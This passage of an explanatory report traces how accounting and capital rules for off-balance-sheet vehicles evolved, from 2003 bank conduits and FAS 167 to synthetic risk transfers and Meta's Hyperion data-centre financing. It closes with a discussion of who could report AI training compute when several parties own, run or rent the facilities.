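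Some of these changes may have been legitimate. The SEC staff argued that if sponsors had truly given up control or risk to stay outside FIN 46R, the rule would have improved reporting even without more consolidation. The buyer of an expected loss note took on a risk that the bank had previously borne. If accounts are meant to show who pays for ordinary defaults, it is defensible for the buyer to consolidate the conduit. But an investor who wanted to know whether Citigroup could survive a crisis needed to know who would bear the other 99.9 per cent.

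### Results outside banking

The test worked better on companies that did not reorganise to avoid it. A later article in the magazine CFO, based on 300 quarterly reports, found that most companies outside banking had quietly accepted the rule and put assets that plainly belonged to them back on their balance sheets. Sempra Energy, a Californian utility group, did this with a $630 million lease arrangement, and its controller agreed that it belonged there.

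The test also caught relationships unlike Enron's. The homebuilder Hovnanian paid deposits for the right to buy land later. It had $27.4 million at risk in those deposits but had to add almost nine times that amount to its balance sheet. Sempra identified seven small power plants that it might have to consolidate because it bought much of their output under a federal law. The plants' owners refused to show the utilities their accounts. FIN 46R excused companies that could not get the information, so in those cases the owners' refusal kept a rule based on economic substance from being applied.

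To measure the wider effect, the SEC staff examined filings by the country's 100 largest companies and 100 others chosen at random. Only 3.5 per cent had said that FIN 46 would have a material effect on them. About 23 per cent later reported consolidating variable interest entities, with $208 billion of assets between them. Most filings did not make clear whether the new rule was the reason, and the staff could not tell whether it had significantly increased the number of special-purpose entities in sponsors' accounts.

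The staff estimated a total of $516 billion for all US-listed companies. They got about $311 billion of that by multiplying the $3.1 billion found at the randomly chosen companies by 100, so a few unusual companies could have changed the estimate a great deal.

Their study also described two problems that FIN 46 did not solve. One was that companies restructured in anticipation of a rule. In 1976 FASB required companies to report some leases as debt, and they rewrote their leases to fall just short of the limits. The staff estimated that by 2005 US companies had committed to $1.25 trillion in lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets.

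Accountants call the other difficulty the unit of account problem, which means deciding how many contracts to treat as one transaction. Enron had used a circle of three contracts that the staff described as follows:

- A bank paid an intermediary in advance for a commodity.
- The intermediary paid Enron in advance for the same commodity.
- Enron promised to buy the commodity from the bank later, at a higher price than the bank had paid.

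Each contract looked like an ordinary commodity trade. Together they cancelled out the commodity's price risk, leaving a loan from the bank to Enron. Enron accounted for the contracts separately, so it reported the borrowed money as cash from its operations. FIN 46 gave accountants a way to decide who should consolidate an entity, but they still had to recognise when several contracts formed a single deal.

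### The 2004 capital exemption

Even when a bank consolidated a conduit, US bank regulators let it exclude the conduit's assets from its main capital calculation. They introduced this exclusion as a temporary measure in October 2003 and made it permanent on 20 July 2004, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs* (2004).

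In the rule's Federal Register notice, the regulators reasoned that a sponsor's risk was usually limited to the guarantees it had given, and that customers who sold assets to a conduit had supplied protection of their own. They therefore considered it excessive to require capital against every asset, and required it against the guarantees instead.

Liquidity guarantees lasting a year or less had required no capital, and the regulators had proposed requiring 20 per cent of the normal amount. They received only 13 comment letters. Seven objected that 20 per cent was too high, citing banks' low past losses, and six of those suggested 5 to 10 per cent. The regulators settled on 10 per cent, which they said was also closer to what banks' own models required. The argument from low past losses, like the expected loss calculations, relied on years without a severe crisis.

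The regulators understood that a liquidity guarantee could cover credit losses. They wrote that banks mostly bought rated assets from conduits at more than the market price, which amounted to protecting investors against loss. But they imposed the full charge only if the guarantee allowed the bank to buy assets that were seriously overdue or rated below investment grade. Most sponsors' guarantees already excluded rated assets below investment grade, so that condition had little effect on them.

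They refused one request. A commenter wanted conduit assets left out of the leverage ratio too. The regulators kept consolidated conduits in that ratio because they wanted a simple second check based on the published accounts. But expected loss notes removed conduits from the published accounts, so a bank that used them avoided the second check as well. For an invented conduit with $10 billion of company loans, fully covered by a short-term liquidity guarantee and nothing else, the combinations were:

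| Treatment | Capital required at 8% | Assets counted in the leverage ratio |
|---|---:|---|
| Bank consolidates, with no exemption | $800 million | $10 billion |
| Bank consolidates, with the 2004 exemption | $80 million | $10 billion |
| Buyer of an expected loss note consolidates | $80 million | $0 |

If the conduit held AAA-rated securities instead, the capital figures would be a fifth as large, because those securities had a 20 per cent risk weight. Regulators ended the exemption in a rule published in January 2010, according to the FDIC's *Reporting Guidance for the Optional Transition Mechanism for Risk-Based Capital* (2010).

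### The market before and after

Growth in conduit paper stopped in late 2001, around the time FASB began its review. Satow (2002), in *Is the Financial Accounting Standards Board overreacting to Enron's manipulation*, estimated the market at $750 billion in December 2002. By January 2004 it was $650 billion, according to the Federal Reserve data that Acharya and colleagues use. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the decline that Bens and Monahan found.

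Growth resumed in late 2004, after regulators settled the capital rules and banks restructured their conduits. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007, and the whole market reached $1.3 trillion.

Acharya and colleagues take the timing as a sign that low capital requirements encouraged banks to sponsor conduits. The evidence is suggestive, but the 2004 rule raised the charge on liquidity guarantees, while removing the threat of a much higher one. The accounting question was settled at about the same time, so the timing cannot separate the effect of the capital rule from that of the expected loss notes. US mortgage securities, which many conduits bought, also boomed in those years.

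### Europe, Spain and Portugal

In the early 2000s, European banks began adopting international accounting standards that required them to consolidate their conduits, but most European regulators did not change their capital rules to match. A bank could therefore show a conduit's assets in its published accounts and still treat them as off-balance-sheet when calculating its capital. This meant European banks did not need expected loss notes to keep their capital requirements low.

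In January 2007, German sponsors still had $204 billion of paper outstanding and British sponsors had $196 billion, compared with $492 billion for American sponsors. Consolidated accounts were therefore not enough to make banks give up conduits when the capital requirement stayed low.

Acharya and colleagues found no banks that sponsored conduits in Spain and Portugal, where banks had to hold full capital against conduit assets. This is what one would expect if banks used conduits mainly to hold less capital, and it suggests that a regulator could remove the capital advantage without deciding who bore most of the expected losses.

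The comparison with Spain and Portugal is weak evidence that the capital rule was the cause, however. There are only two countries, and their banks may have differed from others in how they funded themselves, what they invested in or how closely supervisors watched them. Many large banks elsewhere had no conduits either. In the sample of 126 large American and European banks, at least half of the yearly observations showed no conduit paper, so a small group of banks without any is less surprising. The comparison also does not show whether Spanish and Portuguese banks took similar risks in other forms. A country that switched from a low charge to a full one while its neighbours did not would provide a better test.

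## The accounting and capital rules rewritten after 2008

In June 2009 FASB stopped using average losses to decide who must consolidate a variable interest entity. Under its new standard, Statement No. 167 (FAS 167), whoever runs the entity must consolidate it if they also have a significant stake in its results. Seven months later, US bank regulators ended the exemption that had let banks hold very little capital against conduits.

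These changes closed the route that Citigroup and other sponsors had taken in 2003. Banks still pay outside investors to help them lower their capital requirements, but the investors now usually put up cash in advance to cover losses.

### Power and a potentially significant stake

FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), which put FAS 167 into the US accounting code, requires a company to consolidate a variable interest entity if it has both:

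- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

Several companies may have a significant stake, but at most one can have the power. Companies no longer had to calculate expected losses, and that calculation alone could not settle the question.

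One of FASB's worked examples closely resembles a conduit with an expected loss note. The conduit has $100 of assets, funded by $98 of commercial paper and $2 of junior notes. Outside investors hold all the paper and notes. The junior notes absorb the first $2 of credit losses, and the sponsor covers the next $5. The sponsor also promises to provide cash if the conduit cannot renew its paper, but not against assets in default. The sponsor chooses which companies may sell assets to the conduit, approves the assets and sets the paper's maturity. The investors have no say in these decisions.

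The sponsor therefore has power over the conduit, and its guarantees and fees give it a potentially significant stake. It consolidates the conduit even though the noteholders lose money first.

Under the 2003 rule, the holder of a $20 million note had to consolidate the hypothetical $10 billion vehicle. By the same reasoning, FAS 167 would instead require the sponsor to consolidate it, because the sponsor runs the vehicle and could lose $1,980 million, while the noteholder has no role in running it. No one would have to estimate whether the chance of a crisis was 1 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000.

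FASB also worked through an example involving a structured investment vehicle (SIV). The sponsor holds none of the vehicle's debt or equity and has provided no backup credit, but it manages the investments and earns a share of the profits. It also concludes that it has an implicit responsibility for the vehicle, because a failure would damage its reputation. It must therefore consolidate the vehicle. Citigroup was in a similar position in the autumn of 2007, when it told investors that it had no contractual obligation to support its SIVs. FASB's example is easier to decide than Citigroup's case because the sponsor in the example admits its responsibility.

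Other parts of the standard make power harder to disguise. A company can have power even if it never uses it, or if the power arises only when borrowers default. Accountants must ignore contract terms that have no real effect, as well as investors' right to dismiss a manager unless one investor can use it alone. The FDIC and the other bank regulators explained that sponsors must continually review their conclusion, whereas the 2003 rule required them to reconsider it only after certain events.

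### How a sponsor could still avoid having the power

If two unrelated companies must both agree to the most important decisions about a vehicle, neither has power over it, so neither consolidates it. For example, two banks could set up a $10 billion vehicle, each guarantee half of its debt, and require joint consent for every purchase. Each bank could lose billions of dollars, yet the vehicle would not appear in either bank's accounts.

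Such an arrangement may be honest, as it was when Enron shared control of JEDI with CalPERS until 1997. FASB tried to exclude sham partners by treating some people as the sponsor's agents, including its employees and anyone to whom it gave or lent a stake. An auditor still has to judge whether an apparently independent partner would ever refuse the sponsor.

A sponsor could also give the power to someone with a small stake. In another FASB example, a vehicle holds $100 of commercial mortgages, funded by $94 of bonds and $6 of equity. The equity owner also manages any loans that go bad, which is the activity that matters most, so it consolidates all $100. An investor who owned all $94 of the bonds but had no say over the loans would consolidate nothing. FASB told accountants to treat a large stake with little stated power as a warning sign, but not as decisive.

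These possibilities follow from the wording of the standard and are not evidence of how often sponsors exploit them. A simpler weakness is that each company makes its own assessment. Two companies could therefore both conclude that they must consolidate the same entity, as a legal note from Mondaq (2009) points out. By the same reasoning, each could conclude that the other has the power, so neither would consolidate it. Judgements of this kind also determine who consolidates the vehicles that finance AI data centres.

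The international standard, IFRS 10, issued in 2011, uses a similar test. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use that power to affect those returns. IFRS 10 applies this test to every kind of entity, whereas US companies must first decide whether an entity is a variable interest entity. If it is not, they generally look at who holds most of the votes. Under both standards, a party that can direct an entity only by acting together with others does not control it.

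### The end of the conduit exemption

FAS 167 would have had much less effect on banks' capital if regulators had kept the 2004 exemption for conduits. According to HousingWire, analysts expected regulators to give banks similar relief from the new standard. Instead, the regulators abolished the exemption in the Federal Register of 28 January 2010. They had granted it because they believed a sponsor's risk was limited to what its contracts required it to cover, but the crisis showed this was wrong for some conduits.

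For the hypothetical conduit with $10 billion of company loans, the two changes together raised the capital requirement from $80 million to $800 million. They also raised the assets counted in the sponsor's leverage ratio from zero to $10 billion.

The regulators had received about 41 comment letters. Many banks objected that FAS 167 was based on control, while capital was supposed to cover credit risk. They argued that a sponsor should not need capital for the share of a vehicle's losses that outside investors had agreed to bear. They also defended multi-seller conduits, which lent to the banks' customers and had suffered few losses even in the crisis.

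The regulators accepted that customer conduits seemed safer. But the banks had not identified features that reliably distinguished vehicles they would rescue from those they would let fail, particularly in a crisis. Without such criteria, a bank could design a risky conduit to resemble a safe one. The regulators therefore chose a rule that would sometimes require too much capital. They also accepted that a vehicle's sponsor and a bank that had invested in it might both hold capital against the same assets.

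Most commenters asked for at least three years to adjust. The regulators let banks leave the newly counted assets out of the risk-based calculation for two quarters, and half of those assets for another two. A bank could not use this relief for a vehicle it had already supported beyond its contractual duty. The regulators allowed no delay for the leverage ratio.

The regulators also gave supervisors the power to treat an unconsolidated vehicle as if the bank had consolidated it. They were concerned that a bank might design a vehicle to avoid FAS 167 while keeping risks that its capital did not cover, including the risk that it would rescue the vehicle without having promised to. One commenter asked for standards on when supervisors would use this power, but the regulators adopted it without any. A bank that finds a new way around the accounting test therefore cannot be sure that it will need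 less capital, but honest banks are also less certain how much they will need.

### The leverage ratio and step-in risk

Banks had used expected loss notes to get around the long-standing US leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights but counts only the assets on a bank's balance sheet. Basel III, the international rules that supervisors agreed after the crisis, introduced a broader leverage ratio. A bank's Tier 1 capital must equal at least 3 per cent of its total exposure, which includes many guarantees and lending commitments as well as balance-sheet assets.

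A bank holding $10 billion of AAA-rated securities with a 20 per cent risk weight needs $160 million of capital under the basic 8 per cent requirement. The leverage ratio requires $300 million, and the bank cannot reduce that sum by finding assets with a lower risk weight. But because the ratio requires the same amount for $10 billion of risky loans, a bank constrained only by it would have a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones that pay more. The leverage ratio therefore works better as a backstop to the risk-based requirement than as a replacement.

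Neither ratio fully deals with rescues like Citigroup's. The Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) defines step-in risk as the risk that a bank will support a struggling entity outside its accounts when no contract requires it to, or by more than a contract requires. The committee's 2017 guidelines require banks to look for unconsolidated entities that they might rescue, estimate the possible effect and report to their supervisors, but they impose no automatic capital charge.

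With such a report, a supervisor in 2007 could have questioned Citigroup about all its SIVs' assets, not just the credit it had made available to them. The report's usefulness would have depended heavily on the bank's candour, because the bank makes the first assessment itself.

### The assets that returned and the evidence on conduits

On 1 January 2010, the new accounting standards added about $137 billion of assets to Citigroup's balance sheet and about $88 billion to JPMorgan Chase's. Most of these assets were credit-card loans that the banks had sold to trusts, and a smaller share came from conduits. Regulators had already allowed for the change in their 2009 stress test of the 19 largest US banking groups, and expected the largest banks to remain well above the minimum capital ratios.

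It is much harder to tell how ending the exemption affected the amount of conduit business. The run had shrunk the market by more than a third by the end of 2007, two years before the rule changed. A further decline after 2010 could be due to the new capital charge, the new accounting or investors' memories of the run.

*Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Chen, 2022) studies how shareholders treated banks while the exemption was in force. It uses data on US banking groups from April 2001 to September 2009, about 18 per cent of which had given liquidity guarantees to conduits. It matches those that had with other groups of similar size and balance sheets.

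The study relies on the fact that a liquidity guarantee costs the bank more when the conduit's paper matures sooner, because investors are more likely to be repaid before the assets count as defaulted. At average rates of late mortgage payment, when the share of paper maturing overnight rose by one standard deviation, the average guarantor's market value fell by 0.62 to 0.77 per cent. Chen found no similar effect for credit guarantees, under which the bank bears the losses no matter when the paper matures. Shareholders thus seem to have noticed a risk for which regulators required little or no capital.

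Banks that had given liquidity guarantees also had Tier 1 ratios between 1.2 and 2.6 percentage points higher than the banks they were matched with, depending on the method. Chen concludes that pressure from shareholders offset some of the harm done by the exemption. The higher ratios seem to conflict with the finding by Acharya and colleagues that banks with less equity relative to total assets had larger conduits. The two studies used different capital measures and different banks, so both results may be correct, but together they make it less clear that weak banks were the main users. Chen's data end before the exemption did, so they cannot show how many conduits the exemption had kept in business.

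### Synthetic risk transfers

After 2008, banks also made growing use of synthetic risk transfers (SRTs) to reduce their capital requirements. In an SRT, a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to cover some of the losses on them. The loans stay on the bank's balance sheet, so consolidation is not in dispute.

The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank with €2 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 55 per cent. At 8 per cent, the bank needs €88 million of capital. It then pays investors to bear losses between €20 million and €180 million:

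| Losses on the loans | Who bears them | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---:|
| First €20 million | Bank | €20.0 million |
| Next €160 million | Investors | €0 |
| Anything above €180 million | Bank | €21.8 million |
| Total | | €41.8 million |

The bank must hold a euro of capital for each euro of the first losses. The remaining €1,820 million gets a risk weight of 15 per cent, because losses must exceed 9 per cent of the loans before they reach it. The total capital requirement falls by 52.5 per cent.

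If the loans lose €10 million, the bank bears it all, but if they lose €100 million, investors pay €80 million. In most deals investors post cash or other good collateral for the full amount in advance, so the bank does not depend on their ability to pay later. Enron's Swap Sub, by contrast, had little except Enron's own shares to cover Enron's losses.

In euro-area SRTs, the bank usually covers first losses equal to 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the loans' value, slightly more than its expected loss. Investors cover the unusually large losses beyond that. An expected loss note did roughly the reverse, since its buyer covered ordinary losses and the bank kept the risk of a crisis. In the United States, SRT investors generally take the first losses, but they typically cover losses of up to 12.5 per cent of the loans' value, far more than an expected loss note did.

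*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), estimates that SRTs protected almost €800 billion of loans at the end of 2024. New deals that year covered €260 billion of loans, up from €55 billion in 2016. More than 100 banks have used SRTs.

The average saving is still modest. Among 44 banks that had used SRTs, the deals raised the main capital ratio (common equity to risk-weighted assets) by about 0.43 percentage points on average, compared with average ratios of 14 to 16 per cent in the main markets. But a few banks gained more than one point, and the Basel Committee cites research showing that several European banks had protected over a quarter of their corporate lending.

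An SRT does not reduce a bank's capital requirement under the Basel III leverage ratio, because the bank still owns the loans. In the committee's example, that requirement would be €60 million both before and after the deal. A bank therefore gains little regulatory benefit from an SRT if the leverage ratio is its tighter limit.

### How supervisors test a transfer

Supervisors in several countries use numerical tests to decide whether an SRT qualifies for capital relief. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a bank that buys protection for a middle layer of losses must transfer at least half of the relevant risk-weighted amount. If it buys protection for the first losses, the minimum can be 80 per cent. Canada requires risk-weighted assets to fall by at least 60 per cent. The United States sets no minimum share, and its supervisors generally do not require advance approval.

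European rules combine a bright-line numerical test with a substance test. Even if a deal passes the numerical test, EU supervisors may refuse capital relief if they think the bank has not transferred enough risk to justify it. The European Central Bank (ECB) asks for at least three months' notice of a deal so that its staff can examine the terms.

Supervisors tightly restrict clauses that would let a bank end the protection early. Suppose losses on the €2 billion of loans reach €50 million and more seem likely. If the bank cancelled the contract to spare the investors further losses, it would take back a risk for which it had stopped holding capital. The committee regards this as a form of step-in risk.

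### Whether the risk really leaves the banks

The case that SRTs transfer risk is considerably stronger than it was for conduits. The BIS article credits the post-2008 rules, which set more accurate capital charges for securitizations, discourage or ban repackaging the protection into further securities, and require banks to keep a share of the risk. The Basel Committee found no current examples of repackaging.

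Investors have also paid for losses in a similar market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guarantee many US mortgages, have sold part of their credit risk to investors since 2013. By the end of 2023, their programmes had covered about $6.7 trillion of mortgages. According to the committee, investors absorbed substantial losses in periods of stress. Banks' own SRTs have not been through comparable stress, because their market grew while loan losses were low.

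An SRT can transfer risk and still leave a bank weaker. In *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?*, Osberghaus and Schepens (2026) examined individual deals in the euro area, the largest SRT market, and found that banks transferred loans whose capital requirement was high for their actual risk. To check that the requirement was the cause, Osberghaus and Schepens used a regulation that made some loans' risk weights jump without making the loans riskier. This is better evidence of motive than a comparison of strong and weak banks, which may differ in many other ways.

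Greenspan's safety-valve argument would justify such deals if they only corrected an excessive charge, but a bank can use the capital it saves to make other loans. In the Basel Committee's example, the bank saves €46.2 million, enough at 8 per cent to support about €578 million of new corporate loans with a 100 per cent risk weight. If the investors took over less risk than the new loans add, the bank ends up with more risk and the same capital. Osberghaus and Schepens report that banks reuse the capital and become "effectively less capitalized".

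The BIS article also finds that EU banks with lower capital ratios are more likely to use SRTs, but a ratio one percentage point lower raises the likelihood by only a quarter of a percentage point. Large banks are also more likely to use them, since they can more easily afford the expertise.

In a conference discussion also titled *Synthetic, but How Much Risk Transfer?*, Segura (2025) highlighted the study's further finding that banks monitor loans less closely after transferring their risk. If so, a deal may increase total losses as well as change who bears them. A bank that keeps the first losses has some reason to stay careful, but less once losses have used up its share.

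The protection also expires, typically after two to four years in EU deals, and a bank may want to keep lending to the same customers for longer. If investors will not renew the protection in a recession, the bank in the example must find €46.2 million of capital or reduce its lending, possibly at the same time as other banks. This is less dangerous than the 2007 run on conduits, because a bank whose SRT expires needs more capital but does not suddenly have to repay the lenders who funded the loans. Sweden requires banks that rely heavily on such deals to hold extra capital against this risk.

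### Investors who borrow from banks

Some of the risk can return to the banking system if investors borrow from banks to buy SRT notes. In an example from the Basel Committee, a fund buys a $100 note with $40 of its own money and $60 borrowed from a second bank, which takes the note as security. The note pays 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate, and the loan costs 3 points above it. Borrowing therefore raises the fund's return on its own money from 5 to 8 points above the risk-free rate.

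If the note then loses $70 of its value and the fund has no other money, the fund loses its $40 and the second bank loses the other $30. The first bank has transferred its risk, and a supervisor who examined only that bank would find nothing wrong. The loan to the fund is short, usually 3 to 12 months, while the note lasts for years. The second bank could refuse to renew the loan in a crisis, but it might then have to sell a note that few people would buy.

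This borrowing seems limited so far, though the evidence is thin. British supervisors questioned some large international banks and found financing connected with about 10 per cent of the global SRT market. They also found that some banks had counted the notes as collateral imprudently and might have held too little capital as a result. In the euro area, only a few large banks seem to be active lenders. But Osberghaus and Schepens found that, among investors that borrowed from euro-area banks, total borrowing rose around the time the investors entered an SRT.

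The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, thinks banks are undermining the integrity of significant risk transfers (SRTs) by financing private credit funds, according to *FSB warns of ‘circles of risks’ in bank risk transfer deals*. These funds lend to companies and also buy SRT notes, so a bank may be exposed to the same fund in several ways.

Some lending never passes through a bank's balance sheet. In their 2009 comment letters, banks warned US regulators that higher capital requirements would help competitors not subject to bank rules, although they gave little evidence of how much. Private credit has since grown quickly. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports the Financial Stability Board's concern about rising defaults, poor transparency and private credit funds' deepening links with banks.

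Tighter bank rules may have contributed to that growth, but so did investors' search for higher returns. A private credit fund that makes a loan with its own investors' money has not evaded a bank capital requirement, since no bank bears the loss. If the fund borrowed the money from a bank, part of the loss may fall on that bank. Supervisors still lack reliable data on how often SRT investors borrow from banks.

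## AI companies' data-centre financing vehicles

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build and own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. A special-purpose entity borrowed $27 billion for the project. Meta will rent the whole campus and has guaranteed much of its value, but it keeps both the campus and the debt off its balance sheet.

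In this deal, a company that trains AI models faces the old question of whether it must consolidate a financing vehicle in its accounts. The deal also makes training compute harder to count, because one company may own a data centre while a second runs it and a third trains models there.

### Who owns, funds and uses Hyperion

When it announced the deal, Meta (2025) said the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure would cost about $27 billion. It did not mention servers, so the chips and the buildings may have different owners. Blue Owl's funds took 80 per cent of the venture and paid in about $7 billion in cash. Meta kept 20 per cent, contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion in return.

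The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren points out that the borrower was Beignet Investor, not Meta. Beignet is a special-purpose entity with the majority interest in the venture. The investment manager PIMCO committed $18 billion. Another manager, BlackRock, bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

| Role | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Owner of the campus | The joint venture (Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20%) |
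| Borrower | Beignet Investor |
| Lenders | PIMCO, BlackRock and other bond investors |
| Manager of construction and property | Meta |
| Tenant of the whole campus | Meta |
| Guarantor of the campus's value | Meta, for the first 16 years |

### A short lease and a long guarantee

In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta told investors that the leases will start in 2029. Each has an initial term of four years, which Meta can extend to a total of up to 20 years. Rent for the initial terms totals about $12.31 billion, less than half of what Beignet borrowed. Lenders with only that rent to rely on would depend on Meta renewing the leases or on someone else wanting a giant data centre in rural Louisiana.

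Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if it leaves and the campus is worth less than a set amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if it has fallen to $20 billion when Meta leaves and the campus is worth $14 billion, Meta pays the venture $6 billion, provided certain other conditions are met. The guarantee helped set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

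The guarantee's 16-year term closely fits the lease. If each renewal also lasts four years, Meta last chooses whether to stay at the end of year 16. It then either stays and owes rent until year 20, or leaves and the guarantee applies. Once the leases begin, the lenders can therefore rely on either Meta's rent or its guarantee almost until their bonds mature.

The rating agency S&P rated the bonds A+ because of Meta's backing, but they still yielded 6.58 per cent at issue, close to the rate on junk bonds. Meta paid more than it would have on its own bonds, according to IFR's opinion column *Hyperion irony* (2026). Each extra percentage point on $27 billion costs $270 million a year.

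### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

Under FAS 167, Meta must consolidate the venture if it has both power over its most important activities and a potentially significant stake. The stake is clearly large enough. At the end of March 2026 Meta put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion:

| Part of the exposure | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---:|
| Meta's investment in the venture so far | 2.37 |
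| Rent for the initial lease terms | 12.31 |
| Guarantee, at its highest | about 28 |
| Money Meta still has to contribute | about 3.3 |

Meta did not publish the last figure separately; it is the total minus the others. The total is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The rent pays for space that Meta wants, and Meta would owe close to $28 billion under the guarantee only if the campus became almost worthless soon after opening. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee improbable and has recorded no liability for it.

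The accounting therefore depends on who controls the vehicle's most important decisions. Meta concluded that these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It reasoned that it is not the primary beneficiary because it does not control them.

This makes some sense, because the venture's income is fairly steady whoever is in charge while Meta pays rent, and the owners stand to gain or lose most if Meta leaves. FASB reasoned similarly in its commercial-mortgage example, where power lay with whoever managed the bad loans.

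Nobody can find a new tenant until Meta decides to leave, which under a four-year lease starting in 2029 would normally be 2033 at the earliest. Until then, Meta manages the construction, looks after the property and chooses whether to renew. Critics also argue, as in GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026), that Meta knows how to operate data centres whereas Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta's expertise alone does not settle how much control it has, because a manager whom the owners can overrule may have little power. Meta's quarterly report does not explain how far Blue Owl's funds can overrule Meta on construction or budgets, so outsiders cannot check.

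Meta avoids consolidating a data-centre financing vehicle by giving a great deal of weight to the possibility that Meta will leave, which may never happen. This differs from 2003, when banks avoided consolidation because the test gave very little weight to a rare disaster.

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the conclusion without qualification but listed it as a critical audit matter, calling the work "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required". US auditors must report such matters under standards set by a regulator that Congress created after Enron and Andersen collapsed. The IFR columnist thinks the decision was a close call and that another auditor might have required consolidation. In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's, which had not rated the bonds, criticised the largest data-centre companies for disclosures that "may not show the full picture" of their liabilities.

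The columnist also wonders why Meta bothered with the arrangement, since it did not seem short of borrowing capacity. Consolidating the $27 billion of debt would have increased its long-term debt of $58.75 billion by almost half, but Meta earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Meta does seem to have cared about its credit rating, since Ren reports that it asked Moody's and S&P before closing the deal whether the arrangement would endanger its investment-grade rating.

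### How Hyperion differs from Enron and the conduits

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI debt at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) likens the method to Enron's but notes that all of it is legal.

Hyperion resembles Chewco in that a separate entity borrows and the company that benefits bears much of the risk. But unlike Chewco's manager, Blue Owl is independent of the company it deals with, and its funds contributed billions of dollars, part of which they borrowed.

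Meta has published its share of the venture, the length and cost of the leases, the size of the guarantee and its reason for not consolidating it. An investor who disagrees with that reason can add the $27 billion back to Meta's debt. Enron's investors could not make this correction for Chewco until Enron restated its accounts.

Disclosure is limited here too. Meta's balance sheet includes only its $2.37 billion investment, while the other $43 billion or so of possible exposure appears in a note. Beignet sold its bonds in a private market where exact numbers are hard to obtain, according to The Information.

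Other critics compare these vehicles to those of the 2008 financial crisis. Sa-Pyung Sean Shin, in The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), treats Hyperion as a sign that the danger of moving risks off balance sheets has been forgotten in the AI boom. The comparison is weaker on funding than on accounting, because Beignet's bonds run for about 24 years and its lenders cannot stage a run like the one on conduits. Trouble could still develop more slowly. If demand for AI computing fell, Meta might want to leave several campuses just as data centres everywhere lost value, and it would then owe money under several guarantees at once.

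Some post-crisis safeguards may not apply to these deals. In a 2026 letter, the SEC's staff agreed that data-centre securitizations fall outside a US requirement that sponsors keep part of the risk (Stan, 2026, *Data centre securitisation*). Lawyers expect sponsors to put in less equity as a result, although the letter has no legal force.

### The position in late 2026

Meta has committed more than $50 billion to Hyperion, five times the amount it first announced, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. At the start of December 2026, the state's utility regulator was due to vote that month on the power company Entergy's plan to supply the campus. Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*, describe growing opposition from landowners and environmentalists. If Meta left, its guarantee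 would not directly compensate electricity customers, because Meta would pay the money to the venture.

The IFR columnist doubted that Hyperion could serve as a template, because the next company's auditor might not accept the structure. Five months later, Meta used almost the same terms for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced a $14 billion venture, to be owned 80 per cent by BlackRock's funds and 20 per cent by Meta, with $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases renewable to 20 years and a guarantee of about $13 billion. Meta will again manage the construction and the property, and will at first be the only occupant. According to *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026), most of the cost stays off Meta's balance sheet. The second deal shows that Meta could reuse the structure, but not that a company with a stricter auditor could use it.

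Meta's non-cancelable contracts, which are separate from leases that have yet to begin, have grown even faster, from $237.67 billion at the end of March to $454.52 billion at the end of September. Most of the September total relates to AI infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*.

### When another company owns the chips

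Many of those contracts are for computing capacity that Meta rents from cloud companies. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, finances its purchases with loans secured on particular customers' contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026) describes an $8.5 billion loan signed in March 2026, reportedly backed by contracts with Meta, and a planned loan of about $4.5 billion backed by chips and another Meta contract. Earlier loans relied on contracts with customers that reportedly included Microsoft and OpenAI.

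Outside investors own most of the Hyperion campus, and Meta manages and uses it. CoreWeave, by contrast, has the chips and must deliver the computing. Its lenders have a claim on the chips if it fails to pay, and the customer decides what to run on them. In a third arrangement, a smaller company, CleanSpark, is developing a data centre for Meta and had to offer investors large concessions to finance it, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

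### Who could report the computing

If a law required the owner of every large data centre to report the training done there, the duty at Hyperion would fall on a joint venture owned mostly by investment funds. The venture would know the rent and the size of the buildings, but would have no obvious reason to know which models its tenant was training.

Placing the duty on the operator instead would work better at Hyperion, where the operator is also the user. At a cloud company such as CoreWeave, it would produce a record of how many chips each customer rented and for how long, but the company might still not know whether a customer had trained one model or several.

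The earlier example was a model trained with 130 units of compute under a threshold of 100. Suppose the developer runs 60 units on a campus it leases, 40 with one cloud company and 30 with another. The landlord and the two cloud companies could each report their own part accurately, and every reported amount would be below the threshold. Only the developer can be relied on to know that the three parts produced one model.

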